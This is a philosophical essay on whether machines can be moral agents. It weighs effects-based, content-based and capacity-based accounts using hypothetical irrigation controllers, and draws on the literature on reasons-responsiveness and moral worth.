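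Harm that sets back the agent's own goal would be evidence of the same kind. Suppose a car had learned to leave its best route whenever it saw a person near a puddle, and to drive through the puddle and soak them, even though this set back its goal as much as Myrtle's detour does. If Myrtle's detour shows an intention to help, the car's detour shows an intention to harm, and the car's reasons are just as much about a patient. Porter discusses only the helpful machine because she needs only one way a machine could qualify.

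Porter treats altruism as sufficient for moral agency, describing it as one pathway to it. She treats the ability to act for moral reasons as necessary, since this is what the mosquito and Powers's machine lack. She defines a moral agent as one "capable of responding to other-regarding or moral reasons", and she includes children, some animals and arguably institutions, such as a health regulator that approves a vaccine for the sake of citizens' health. The "or" in her definition leaves open whether every moral reason has to be about others. Because the definition says "capable", the condition concerns an agent's abilities and not the reason behind each of its acts, so Porter's final position is partly a capacity view.

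### Objections to machine agency that don't concern content

In a later paper, *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (2025), Porter, Ryan and colleagues argue that AI systems aren't moral agents because "they cannot choose not to act as they do". They count institutions as moral agents because the people in them can choose. On this account, Myrtle wouldn't be a moral agent if it couldn't have chosen to drive on, even if its reasons were about the person on the pavement. This is in some tension with the thesis, where Porter accepted Harry Frankfurt's argument that someone can be responsible for an act without having been able to do otherwise, though being unable to choose at all may be different from lacking an alternative.

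Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also leave aside what an agent's reasons are about. They argue that current AI systems lack genuine agency because they work within the rigid limits of programmed objectives. If they are right, none of the farming company's four controllers is a moral agent. The content view matters mainly if such objections can be answered, since it gives a reason to exclude Version 1 even if that machine chooses freely and has its own goals.

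### What Powers says about patients

Some of Powers's remarks could be used to defend the content view. Early in his article he predicts that computers will act on moral reasons of their own and will "recognize and value real beings as separate from them". He expects them to acknowledge these beings as moral patients, and so be able to protect and perhaps even respect them. He later argues that norms and values are about moral patients, who exist in the world apart from the agent, and that patients "must be represented by the agent" to become part of its reasons. Near the end he calls the ability to recognise other agents and value patients "the crucial step on the way to moral agency".

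Porter's reconstruction of Powers's argument leaves this out. The remark about representation doesn't by itself contradict the effects view, because Powers is saying what it takes for patients to enter an agent's reasons, not that they must enter them. But he makes the remark while discussing a stronger claim by the philosopher John Haugeland, who held that nothing has original intentionality unless it can think about such matters as its own thoughts, the thoughts of others, the difference between truth and error, or norms and values. Original intentionality is close to what Powers means by having internal intentional states.

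A content condition doesn't follow from these materials. The argument for one would be that a moral agent needs states of its own, that having such states requires an ability to think about norms and values, and that norms and values are about patients. Every moral agent would then have to be able to represent patients, which would exclude Version 1. But Haugeland's list, as Powers quotes it, is joined by "or", so a machine that could think about truth and error might qualify without any thought of values. The argument also doesn't fit Powers's own example of Simon's chess computer, which has no thoughts about anyone's welfare.

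A simpler way to reconcile the remarks with Powers's definition may be to say that a moral agent must be able to recognise and value patients, but can act on a given occasion for reasons about something else. This fits his refusal to call small children moral agents, and it would let him condemn a harmful act done for reasons only about money. But it gives up the effects view, because reasons and effects would no longer be enough for moral agency. The alternative is to read the remarks as a forecast of what advanced machines will be like. That preserves the effects view but makes it hard to see why the ability to value patients should be a "crucial" step towards moral agency. So Porter's objection may refute the effects view without refuting everything Powers believed.

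### How strong the condition should be

The requirement that an agent's reasons be about those it affects has a weaker relative, which concerns what the agent represents, and a stronger one, which concerns what it values:

1. The representation condition requires only that the agent represent the patients it affects, whether or not this makes any difference to what it does.
2. The motive condition requires a patient-referring reason, so an effect on a patient must be part of why the agent acts.
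3. The regard condition also requires the reason to present the patient as a being who matters for its own sake.

The four controllers fare as follows when each deprives the 40 households of water.

| | Representation | Motive | Regard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 (no households in its picture) | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Version 2 (predicts the loss, gives it no weight) | Meets | Fails | Fails |
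| Version 3 (counts the loss against the plan) | Meets | Meets | Depends on why the loss counts |
| Version 4 (uses the loss to clear the land) | Meets | Meets | Fails |

The representation condition is too weak to answer Porter's objection, which was about the content of the agent's reasons. Suppose engineers gave the chess program a camera that labelled the child's hand as a hand, but the label had no effect on the arm. The program would now represent its victim, but it is hard to believe that this would make it a moral agent. Version 2's prediction about the households is more detailed than a label, but it has just as little effect on the gates.

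Still, there is some reason to treat Version 2 differently from Version 1. A requirement to spare the households could be stated in terms Version 2 already has, and its designers might need to change only one weight to make it comply. Version 1 would first need a new model of the valley that includes the households. This makes Version 2 easier to turn into a moral agent, but it does not show that Version 2 already is one.

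At the other end, the regard condition seems too strong. Version 3 meets it if the machine gives weight to the households' loss because going without water is bad for them, but not if the weight stands for the expected cost of lawsuits, even though both machines could choose the same plan. That difference is important, but the condition also excludes Version 4, however clearly it understands what it is doing to the families. A torturer fails the condition too. He knows that his victim can suffer and acts for that reason, but he doesn't treat the suffering as something that counts against what he does. If regard were necessary for moral agency, he wouldn't be a moral agent, and cruelty like his couldn't be morally wrong.

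A defender of the regard condition might say that the torturer sees that his victim matters and tortures him anyway. Some cruel people may be like that, but we don't usually check before deciding that they have done wrong. It seems better to use the regard condition the way Porter uses altruism, as a sure sign of moral agency but not a requirement for it.

The most defensible version of the content view therefore combines the motive condition with a requirement drawn from the mosquito case, that the reason must present the patient as somebody who can be harmed or helped. The torturer meets both conditions. So does the machine in Version 4 if it understands that the households need water and will suffer without it, but perhaps not if it has learned only that occupied plots become vacant when a gate stays shut.

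### Whether the indifferent escape

The motive condition seems to exempt the polluter from moral requirements, since he was thinking only about the cost of having his solvent collected. He could even exempt himself deliberately, by never asking who drinks the water. The farming company could do the same with its controllers. If its managers deleted the households from Version 3's model of the valley, the machine would become Version 1 and stop being a moral agent, even though the families would be just as short of water.

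Deliberate ignorance is the easier case to answer. Someone who avoids looking at a map because it might show houses has already thought about the people in them, and his reason for not looking concerns them. The same goes for managers who delete the households so that the machine will stop sparing them. Porter's account of delegation traces responsibility for a harm back to earlier choices, so those who hand a task to a machine, authorise it for that purpose or set its limits are responsible for the harm it causes, even if they didn't foresee it. If Version 1 isn't a moral agent, the company's people can still be responsible for the dry taps.

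Porter also uses the philosopher Gary Watson's distinction between being exempt from responsibility and having an excuse. A being without the right kind of agency is exempt. Ignorance normally gives an agent only an excuse, and not even that if the agent is responsible for being ignorant. The polluter's failure to ask about his neighbours counts as an excuse, possibly a bad one, and is little evidence of whether he is the kind of being to which moral requirements apply.

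Simple thoughtlessness is a harder case, because the polluter may never have wondered whether anyone lived downstream, and then there is no earlier act of looking away. Powers faces the same problem. He imagines that Smith trips and accidentally strikes Jones with a blunt object, and says this would probably rule out ascribing moral agency. He adds "probably" because Smith may have been grossly negligent in carrying the object. Negligent people do wrong even though their reasons are often not about their victims at all.

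The best reply is to apply the condition to the agent, not to each of its acts. The polluter often acts for reasons about other people, as when he keeps a promise to a friend or parks so that his neighbour can get out. This shows that he is a moral agent, and moral requirements still apply to him when he pollutes the stream. Brey similarly says that we expect adults to have a developed capacity for moral reasoning and to use it, and that we hold them accountable if they act immorally anyway.

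On this reading, the verdict on Version 2 depends on what else it does. If it regularly changes its plans to spare other villages, and gives no weight to losses only when they fall on these 40 households, it is indifferent to them much as a callous person would be. Porter thinks we would naturally resent a machine that responded to some people's needs but not to ours, and that resentment seems to make sense here. But if Version 2 never gives weight to anyone's loss, the content view must say that it isn't a moral agent. This can look perverse, since such a machine is the most indifferent of all. A defender has to accept that complete indifference exempts an agent, but can add that the polluter wouldn't become completely indifferent just by looking away from a stream.

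The reply gives up the claim that the reasons behind a harmful act must be about its victims, and requires only that the agent act for reasons about patients at some time or other. But suppose the company switched on a controller this morning. The controller has never acted for a reason about a household, because none of its plans has affected one yet, though it would give due weight to any household's loss. It would be odd if it could not become a moral agent until one of its plans left a village without water.

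## The view that a capacity to respond to moral reasons is what counts

On the capacity view, a moral agent is a being that can respond to moral reasons. It can have this ability before it has any occasion to use it, just as a new lifeguard can have the ability to rescue people before anyone has needed rescuing. So the controller switched on this morning can be a moral agent even though it has never acted for a reason about a household.

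*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) sets out a version of the view. Semler imagines philosophers helping engineers to build a robot that is a moral agent but isn't conscious. Whether they could succeed depends on what a moral agent must be able to do, and she lists four requirements: intentional action, the possession of moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. A being that meets all four is a "genuine source of moral action", which means roughly that it can act from moral reasons and be responsible for what it does.

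Semler distinguishes having the capacity for moral agency from exercising it. Some philosophers had already argued that a person can do right or wrong without being conscious of her reasons at the time. Semler points out that this argument is about exercising the capacity, and leaves open whether something that is never conscious could have it. The same distinction applies to what an agent's reasons are about. A woman who buys bread because she is hungry acts for a reason that isn't about anyone else, but she is still a moral agent when she does so.

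Gudmunsen sets two conditions for moral agency. The agent must have the capacity to respond adequately to moral reasons and the capacity to be responsible for a sufficiently wide range of actions. He calls moral agency a "resilient status", which children acquire at some point and adults may lose through dementia or brain damage, but which nobody gains and loses during an ordinary day. Prometheus, chained to his rock, can do almost nothing, so he may not currently be responsible for anything, but he is still a moral agent.

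The words "adequately" and "sufficiently wide" exclude very limited machines. A robot might be responsible for cleaning a floor, but it could be responsible for little else. Similarly, a system that could respond to only one moral reason wouldn't respond adequately. Gudmunsen doesn't say exactly where the threshold lies, though he thinks nobody would dispute a standard of rough equivalence to humans.

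### Noticing, recognising and adjusting

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities:

1. The agent can notice morally relevant features of a situation as morally relevant.
2. It can recognise them as reasons for or against doing something.
3. It can adjust its decisions to them, and would decide differently if the reasons were different.

She separates the first two abilities with the example of Aleks, who is choosing between a quick way home that would injure a bystander and a slow way that would injure no one. If Aleks has only the first ability, he picks out the injury as the morally important fact about the quick way. If he also has the second, he counts the injury against going that way. Someone else might have the second ability but be poor at the first. He knows that pain is a reason not to do something, but he struggles to read faces and often can't tell when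 people are in pain.

Semler calls the third ability regulative control. (In debates about free will, the term usually refers to having alternative possibilities.) In her example, a woman dividing money between two people would divide it differently if she learned how each would spend it, or that one had stolen from the other.

Even all three abilities might not be enough for moral agency. Semler imagines a person who recognises moral reasons, weighs them and acts accordingly, but who is only following a moral rulebook. She thinks a moral agent must also understand why an act is wrong. Following the philosopher Alison Hills, she takes this understanding to include being able to explain the wrongness in one's own words and work out what to conclude about a similar case.

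This is a problem for Version 3 of the controller. On the content view, it is a promising candidate for moral agency because it counts the households' loss against the plan. But a machine that subtracts a fixed amount for each dry household might have only that one rule. It might be unable to recognize that poisoning the water, or breaking a promise to supply it, is wrong. If so, it fails Semler's test of understanding, and probably Gudmunsen's test of adequacy too. Gudmunsen requires less than Semler in one respect, since he thinks a person who acted well out of sympathy, but lacked the concepts to explain why, could still be responding to moral reasons.

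### Receptivity and reactivity

Gudmunsen draws on an influential theory of responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions* (2012), a chapter of a book first published in 1998, Fischer and Ravizza explain that an agent has "guidance control" of an action if the action comes from the agent's own reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism here is the process that leads to the action, such as ordinary deliberation.

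Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, explain that this responsiveness consists of receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to turn them into choices and actions. Suppose someone buys a concert ticket for $50. We test whether her mechanism is receptive by imagining cases where the same kind of mechanism operates but she has sufficient reason not to buy the ticket, such as a price of $5 million. If she would recognise that price as a sufficient reason but would see no problem with a price of $6 million, something has gone wrong. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require recognition of reasons to follow an understandable pattern. They also require that at least some of the reasons the mechanism can recognise be moral ones.

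They require much less reactivity. It is enough that in one possible situation, with the same kind of mechanism operating, the agent recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it. They require so little because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", so a mechanism that can react to one reason can react to any. Critics have disputed this claim, and *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) uses psychopathy as a counterexample.

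Fischer and Ravizza's theory concerns responsibility for particular actions, whereas Semler and Gudmunsen ask which beings are moral agents. But the method is useful for both purposes. We can learn what an agent is able to do by asking what it would do in other circumstances, as well as by looking at the reason it acted on this time.

### The driver and the first controller

Suppose a man who is late for a flight speeds through a village as children are leaving school. He knows they are there, but he is thinking only about the departure time. Like the polluter, he takes account of people on other occasions, such as when he slows down because his neighbour's daughter is cycling ahead. He has the capacity to respond to moral reasons and is failing to use it, so on the capacity view we can call him callous without finding some hidden thought about the children among his reasons.

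Version 1 of the controller, by contrast, doesn't represent households at all, so it can't notice that one will lose its water, recognise the loss as a reason, or adjust its plan in response. If we add households or make them poorer or thirstier, it will still open the same gates as long as the fields, channels and weather stay the same. It isn't a moral agent, even though the harm it does is as real as any the driver might do.

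The capacity view also changes how we should judge Version 4, which deprives the households of water to drive them out. On the content view, its aim of driving them out counts in favour of its being a moral agent. On the capacity view, the machine must be able to see the households' suffering as a reason against the plan. A cruel person can usually see this but carries on regardless. Version 4 may be unable to, in which case it is only using a fact about people as it would use a fact about drainage.

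### Whether Version 2 could respond

Version 2 is the hard case because it correctly predicts the households' loss and gives it no weight. It needn't pick out that loss as anything more than one prediction among thousands, so it may not have even the first of Semler's abilities. Aleks with only that ability still picks out the injury as morally important. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, Version 2's problem is one of receptivity. It has no difficulty turning reasons into action, since it readily changes its plans when a reservoir runs low.

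Much depends on how far this blindness extends. Todd and Tognazzini describe a man called Tony who slaps someone to amuse a friend. Tony can recognise everyone else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but not this person's. They think he isn't responsible for this slap, because he couldn't have recognised the reason against it, but that he would be responsible for slapping anyone else. If Version 2 is like Tony and has a blind spot only for these 40 households, it can still be a moral agent, but it has a better excuse than a callous person who could have seen the reason and didn't bother.

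Todd and Tognazzini also consider a Tony who can't recognise anyone's pain as a reason but can recognise every other kind of reason. He can still recognise some moral reasons, such as having made a promise. A Version 2 that can't recognise any moral reasons fails Fischer and Ravizza's test as well as Semler's.

An engineer could make Version 2 weigh the households by changing one number in its objective, but this doesn't show that it has the capacity to do so, as a defender might claim. Fischer and Ravizza's test keeps the kind of mechanism fixed, as in the concert ticket example, where the price changes but the buyer stays the same. The engineer would change the machine and leave the households' loss as it is, so what the machine would do with a different objective seems irrelevant.

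The defender could describe the mechanism more generally, as a planner that pursues whatever objective it has, so that the same mechanism would operate after the engineer's change. But the test would then be far too easy to pass, because any planner would have every capacity that some change to its objective could give it. By the same reasoning, a man would already be able to do whatever brain surgery could enable him to do.

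When the engineer changes the number, she is the one with all three of Semler's abilities. She notices that the households will go without water, recognises this as a reason against the plan, and adjusts the machine. Until she does so, the machine has no capacity to respond to the loss.

### A person who could learn to care

People can change what they care about too. A landowner's son might grow up believing that his tenants' hardships are no concern of his. At 30 he spends a winter in one of their cottages, sees how the cold harms a child's lungs, and has the roof repaired. Before that winter, he gave the tenants' suffering as little weight as Version 2 gives the households'. If he was a moral agent all along, it is unclear why Version 2 isn't one already.

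Being able to learn isn't enough to make someone a moral agent. A newborn baby can learn to care about people, but it isn't a moral agent yet, just as being able to learn French isn't the same as being able to speak it. The landowner's son could already respond to moral reasons before he cared about his tenants. He kept his word to his friends and was ashamed when he hurt his sister, and he came to care about his tenants by extending that capacity. He also changed through what he saw and understood, without anyone altering him directly. Version 2, as described, has no such capacity to extend, and no process by which the households' distress could lead it to revise its objective.

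A different machine might have such a process. Suppose the villagers could explain to it what losing their water would mean, and it then gave more weight to similar losses elsewhere, including kinds no one had mentioned. That machine would be much more like the landowner's son. If it already had some grasp of why such losses matter, it would be reasonable to say that it could respond to moral reasons even before the first villager spoke to it.

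Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, doubts that algorithms can do anything like this. She writes that they can't assess the objective people made them for and change their behaviour accordingly, and that we can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. This is a fair description of Version 2, but it is less clearly true of every machine. Gudmunsen points out that chatbots adapt to prompts and feedback, though adapting to an argument is not necessarily the same as recognising that it gives a good reason.

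### Whether a designed capacity belongs to the machine

Even if the engineer changed Version 2 so that it became fully responsive to moral reasons, the new capacity might not be its own. Fischer and Ravizza require an agent to act from a mechanism of its own, which on their account involves taking responsibility for that mechanism. Ovenden explains in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* that agents do this by seeing themselves as the agents of the behaviour the mechanism produces. A controller with no conception of itself would fail this condition however well it treated the households.

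Philosophers have mostly examined the question through cases of manipulation. In one by Alfred Mele, which Gudmunsen discusses, Ann is a philosopher who loves hard work, and her colleague Beth prefers a more varied life. Their dean has scientists secretly give Beth the same values as Ann. Beth now works just as hard and fully endorses doing so, but many people feel that her diligence isn't really hers. In a case by Derk Pereboom, neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly, which leads him to commit murder years later. Fischer thinks that manipulating an adult can leave them with a mechanism that isn't their own, but that Plum's mechanism is his own because he has had it from the beginning.

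If we apply Fischer's distinction to the controllers, a machine built to respond to moral reasons could own that capacity, while a Version 2 that got it later from an engineer might not, even if their programs ended up identical. It would be strange for timing to matter this much for machines, whose makers may revise them every week. If Version 2 had no views about its objective before the change, there may also be nothing in it for the change to violate.

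Gudmunsen instead proposes that an agent isn't responsible for an action if its causal source was another agent's action. He takes the idea of a causal source from Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias. Roughly, it is the cause most reliably connected with the action across different circumstances. If you decide to go home and do so, the source is normally your decision, but not if a determined kidnapper would have taken you there whatever you decided. Gudmunsen thinks ordinary people pass this test because parents and teachers influence them without being the source of most of what they do. He thinks most designed machines fail it, whether their designers act before or after switching them on. He allows that some kinds of design could avoid this, and he looks for them in artificial systems that evolve.

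This proposal has its own difficulty, because it is hard to believe that so much depends on who or what changed an agent. Mele imagines someone passing through an electrical field that changes her just as the scientists changed Beth. The field isn't an agent, so Gudmunsen's principle doesn't count against her autonomy. By the same principle, Version 2's concern for the households could be its own if lightning happened to change the right number, but not if an engineer typed in the same number.

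The answer bears mainly on Gudmunsen's second condition, the capacity to be responsible. An ability that someone else gave you is still an ability, as sight is after a cataract operation. A redesigned Version 2 might therefore respond to moral reasons perfectly well while its designers remained responsible for what it did. In Gudmunsen's terms it wouldn't then be a moral agent, though it might meet a thinner definition that didn't require responsibility. The unaltered Version 2 meets neither definition, because it can't yet respond to moral reasons.

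### Whether the capacity requires feeling

Véliz objects more generally to the idea that a machine could have this capacity. She uses "moral zombie" for a being that behaves as a human moral agent does but feels nothing. She argues that such a being couldn't be a moral agent, because understanding what it is to inflict pain requires having felt pain, and a being that feels nothing can't value anything. On her view, if a robot offers to carry someone's heavy shopping, the person's sore arms only trigger an instruction and are not a reason for the robot.

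Semler replies that a being can have desires without feelings, including the desire that others be well off. She also questions how much our own experience contributes to moral understanding. We can see why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, though we have no idea what its pain is like, and someone who has never been a refugee can understand why being one matters morally. Véliz answers that we needn't have felt every kind of pain, but we do need some sense of what pain and pleasure are. Semler asks why this small amount of experience should make such a difference to a being that already knows that pain is bad, why people avoid it and what follows for how to treat them. She admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that one could is partly speculative.

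Semler's reply shifts the burden of proof but doesn't settle the matter. Still, the view that moral agency is a standing capacity doesn't depend on her being right. If Véliz is right, the capacity requires sentience, so a controller that feels nothing lacks it. A sentient Version 1 would also lack it, because it still couldn't represent the households.

### Where the content condition went

The capacity view lets a moral agent act for reasons that aren't about anyone, but it still requires the agent to be able to respond to reasons with a certain content, namely moral ones. Version 1 responds very well to reasons about water and wheat, but on this view that doesn't help make it a moral agent. Fischer and Ravizza's theory has the same feature, since it requires a mechanism to be regularly receptive to reasons, some of which must be moral. So although the capacity view seems to avoid the dispute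 about what an agent's reasons must be about, it only moves the content condition from the act to the capacity.

A defender might try to avoid any requirement about the content of an agent's reasons by arguing that general rationality is enough, because a sufficiently rational agent could work out the moral reasons for itself. Some people may be able to do this. But an agent with no means of representing people can reason faultlessly from everything it does represent and still never arrive at a reason about them. The defender would have to add that the agent can come to represent people and see why they matter, which is again a requirement about content.

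If this is right, the capacity view is not neutral between the other two. It rejects the effects view, because it agrees with the content view that having reasons of one's own and real effects isn't enough. It also explains better than the act-by-act version of the content view why it is wrong to call the chess program a moral agent. The program couldn't have had a reason that included the child's finger, whereas a person whose reason for moving the rook left the finger out could have had one. Porter's complaint that harm may be a mere side effect of a machine's reasons therefore needs a further claim about what those reasons could have been about, beyond what they were about on this occasion.

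The capacity view may also change what an agent's reasons must be about. Gudmunsen says that moral reasons typically concern the interests of others, so an agent with the capacity would largely be responding to reasons that refer to moral patients. But he also counts as moral any reason that plays a role in a plausible moral theory. Semler describes an agent that helps a stranger because it believes that helping is morally right and wants to do what is morally right. She counts this as acting for a moral reason, although the rightness of helping moves the agent, which may consider the stranger only as the person it happens to be right to help.

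## Whether moral reasons must mention anyone

If Semler's agent acts for a moral reason when it helps a stranger because helping is right, then moral reasons don't always concern effects on moral patients, which is a serious problem for the content view. Philosophers have argued at length about this motive, but usually to decide when a person deserves credit for acting well, not which beings are moral agents.

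### Doing right without deserving credit

Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, defines the moral worth of an action as how much praise or blame the agent deserves for it. This is different from how good or bad the action is. Two people may give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other only because her accountant urged her to. Their gifts do equal good, but the two donors don't deserve equal praise. Even a utilitarian can accept this. Mill thought the motive makes no difference to whether an act is right but a great difference to what we should think of the person.

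Kant's shopkeeper is the standard example of someone whose right act lacks moral worth. He charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business, so it seems to be an accident that he does the right thing. Arpaly argues that he would deserve no more credit even if an invisible hand ensured that seeking profit always led to right acts, so the accident doesn't lie in the profit motive being unreliable. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a superior book. Similarly, if the channels in the valley ran so that the most productive plan always left the 40 households with water, Version 1 of the controller would never harm them, but it would deserve no credit for that.

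The shopkeeper wants his customers to trust him and come back, so his reason refers to them, but it isn't a moral reason, and neither is the reason of Gudmunsen's helper. A reason may still have to refer to a patient to be moral, even though referring to one isn't enough.

### Responding to what makes an act right

Arpaly concludes that a person deserves praise for a right act if she did it for the reasons that make it right. She needn't know that these are moral reasons, or even believe that she is doing right.

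The main example is Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. He thinks it over, finds no excuse for what he is doing, and resolves to turn Jim in. When the chance comes he can't do it, and he decides that he is weak-willed and might as well stay bad. Philosophers call acting against one's best judgement "akrasia". Arpaly calls Huck's case inverse akrasia, because he does the right thing in going against his judgement.

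Whether he deserves praise depends on why he couldn't turn Jim in. On the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's reading, Huck is merely soft-hearted and can't bear to see a man in chains, so a racist boy does something good by accident. Arpaly prefers a reading on which Huck's time with Jim has changed how he sees him. Jim shares his language, his superstitions and much of his ignorance, and Huck comes to perceive him as a person without ever thinking this through. He even finds himself apologising to Jim. If Huck is reluctant to betray Jim because Jim is a person, he acts for a moral reason, though he has no belief anywhere in his head that he is doing right. (Some critics doubt that this fits the end of the novel, where Huck goes along with an elaborate game that prolongs Jim's captivity. The example works even if Twain had a different boy in mind.)

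Julia Markovits defends a similar view, the Coincident Reasons Thesis, which holds that an act has moral worth if and only if the agent's motivating reasons are the reasons that morally justify it. One objection is that the two sorts of reason can't match completely, because moral reasons have one kind of strength for justifying an act and another for requiring it, whereas motives have only one kind. A stranger's need for a kidney, for example, may be strong enough to justify giving one but not to require it. The dispute over moral agency, however, is about the content of reasons, not their strength.

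On either version, what a moral reason has to be about depends on what makes acts right. If acts are right or wrong only because of what they do to moral patients, as utilitarians think, then every reason of the kind Arpaly and Markovits have in mind is about an effect on a patient. If some acts are right because they keep a promise or obey a just law, then some of those reasons are about the promise or the law instead. Which view is correct is a question for moral theory, and their accounts of moral worth don't settle it.

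### Wanting to do right as such

Suppose three neighbours, on different nights, each find the same boy locked out in the snow and let him in. The first does it to please the boy's father, who is her landlord. The second does it because the boy is cold and frightened, and the third because it is the right thing to do.

The first neighbour is like Kant's shopkeeper. On Arpaly's view, the second deserves praise because the boy's distress is what makes it right to let him in. Others think the third has the motive that matters. Paulina Sliwa argues in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge* that an act has moral worth if and only if the agent is motivated by both her concern for doing right and her knowledge that the act is right. The second neighbour might meet this condition too, but not if he gives no thought to right and wrong.

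Kant distrusted sympathy because it leads to right acts only when circumstances are favourable. If the boy were crying because his mother had taken away his matches, the second neighbour might feel just as sorry for him and hand them back. Zoë Johnson King similarly argues that someone moved by the features that make an act right, but unaware that they make it right, may still do the right thing by accident. This objection turns Arpaly's criticism of the shopkeeper against her own account of Huck.

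Arpaly has a counterexample to the view that wanting to do right is enough to make a right act deserve praise. Ron is an extremist who believes that killing people is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He would like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, and refrains only because he wants to do the right thing. He deserves no praise for this, because Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why he shouldn't kill her. Sliwa can reply that Ron's belief is true but isn't knowledge, since he reached it from a false view of morality. Arpaly allows that requiring knowledge may be a way to defend the claim that the motive is enough, but thinks Huck's case still shows that the motive isn't necessary.

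A different objection is that the third neighbour cares about the wrong thing. Lerm (2024), in *What is moral fetishism?*, distinguishes two accounts of moral worth. On the *de dicto* account, which she attributes to Kant, an act has moral worth only if the agent does it because it is right. On the *de re* account, the agent must do it for the reasons that make it right. Lerm reports that the *de re* account has replaced the *de dicto* account in recent years, and that one popular argument for it is Michael Smith's charge that the *de dicto* motive is a fetish.

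Smith made the charge in *The Moral Problem* while discussing whether a moral judgement can motivate someone by itself. Suppose a good woman becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong, and stops. If the judgement alone didn't move her, something else must have. As Bosco (2025) explains, Smith thinks his opponents have to say it was a standing desire to do whatever is right. He thinks this distorts the psychology of good people, who care directly about things like animal suffering. Someone who cared about suffering only because it was right to would be like a man who visits his sick wife only because husbands should.

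The charge of fetishism seems fair against a person whose only motive is to do what is right, but it is less convincing against someone who has other motives too. A carer at the end of a double shift may have no sympathy left for the man whose sheets she is changing, and be no worse for changing them because it is right. Hallvard Lillehammer argues in *Smith on moral fetishism* (1997) that caring about what is right as such is not a fetish, and that caring directly about what makes acts right isn't always morally better. Bosco also doubts that Smith's argument is decisive.

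For the content view, it matters whether the third neighbour's reason is about the boy. In Davidson's terms, she has a pro attitude towards right acts and believes that letting the boy in is one. Neither state has to be about the cold, but she believes the act is right because she believes the boy is cold. Without the belief that he is cold, she would have left the door shut, so by List's test that belief is a difference-making cause of what she did. A defender of the content view should count her as acting for a patient-referring reason, because otherwise someone who always acted from duty could help people all her life and never qualify as a moral agent.

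### Reasons that mention no effect on anyone

Sometimes a moral reason doesn't depend even indirectly on an effect on a patient. In another of Arpaly's examples, Mary has promised to return a friend's book. She realises that if she doesn't send it she will break her promise and cause needless distress, but it is freezing outside and she stays in. Suppose instead that the friend has forgotten the book and would never miss it. Keeping it would then cause him no distress, but Mary may still think she should go to the post office because she promised. Her reason refers to her friend but not to any effect on him.

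A defender of the content view might say that breaking the promise would wrong the friend, and that this is an effect on him even if he never finds out. That is a very broad use of "effect", since nothing in the friend's life would go any worse. The defender would do better to widen the condition so that reasons about what the agent owes to someone also qualify.

Even this may not be wide enough. A judge tells a juror not to read about the case, and she leaves the newspaper unopened for two weeks, though she is sure nothing in it would change her vote. Courts have such rules to protect defendants, so a full justification of the rule would mention moral patients. But the juror may never have thought about why the rule exists. She obeys it because she thinks jurors ought to obey the judge, and if asked why, she wouldn't mention the defendant.

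Some people also consider certain acts wrong even though they have no victim. Suppose the last person alive, with a day left to live, burns down the last forest for fun, and no animals remain in it. Someone who thinks that only harm to moral patients can make an act wrong will say that this is not wrong, and that we recoil because fires normally hurt someone. Others will say that it is wrong anyway. The content view would be in a weak position if it depended on the first answer, because moral philosophers disagree about it.

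It would face a problem even if the first answer were correct. Suppose the last person wants to burn the forest but puts the matches away because she thinks burning it would be wrong. If she is mistaken, she has responded to a moral reason that doesn't exist. Still, she has asked herself whether an act is wrong and changed her plans because of the answer, which a mosquito or a chess program can't do. Ron is mistaken about morality too, and nobody would conclude that he isn't a moral agent.

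### A machine that obeys a prohibition

Suppose a fifth controller has the same picture of the valley as Version 1, with no people in it, but its makers have also given it a list of forbidden acts. They included shutting gate 9 in July because that gate supplies the households. The controller works out that the most productive plan would shut the gate, finds that the list forbids this, and adopts another plan, so the households keep their water.

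The prohibition explains what the controller does, but that doesn't make it the controller's reason for doing it. *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* (Sandis, 2021) distinguishes the reasons why someone acts from the reasons for which they act. If someone misses a lecture because they overslept, oversleeping is the reason why they missed it, but not a consideration they acted on. They would be acting on such a consideration if they went to the doctor because they keep oversleeping. A robot's program and surroundings supply reasons why it behaves as it does, but it is a separate question whether it also acts on considerations that it takes to favour its behaviour.

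Even if the fifth controller does act on the consideration that shutting the gate is forbidden, that consideration need not be a moral one. A chess program also rejects forbidden moves, and "forbidden" there means only that the rules of chess don't allow them. Each machine has an internal state that rules out an option before the machine compares the rest. This role doesn't make the state a thought about moral wrongness, even if the engineer who typed the list had morality in mind.

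On Arpaly's account, the controller deserves no credit, because appearing on a list is not what makes it wrong to shut the gate. Sliwa's account also requires more than the list, since the controller would have to know that shutting the gate is wrong and care about doing right. People often learn what is wrong from others, but the fifth controller does not gain this knowledge from being told by its makers, because, like Semler's follower of a moral rulebook, it can only obey its prohibition.

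A more capable machine might have a real concept of wrongness and apply it widely. It could then act on the thought that a plan is wrong, which would be a moral reason that isn't about anyone. But it probably couldn't have such a concept if it were unable to represent anyone. It would have no idea whom a promise was made to, or how cruelty differs from harm caused by bad weather. So even if an agent can act for a moral reason that isn't about anyone, it probably needs to be able to think about people to have many such reasons.

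### Whether machines can act for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 against weapons that choose and attack their own targets. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), their first argument is that a machine can exercise moral judgement only if someone can codify moral judgement in a list of principles, and nobody can. If they are right, adding prohibitions to a machine's list would not make it a moral agent. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser draw on John McDowell, who held that any code, however subtle, will sometimes strike us as wrong when applied mechanically. *Should we stop killer robots* replies that machine learning may avoid the problem, because a machine can infer its own principles from a large set of examples without a programmer having to write them down.

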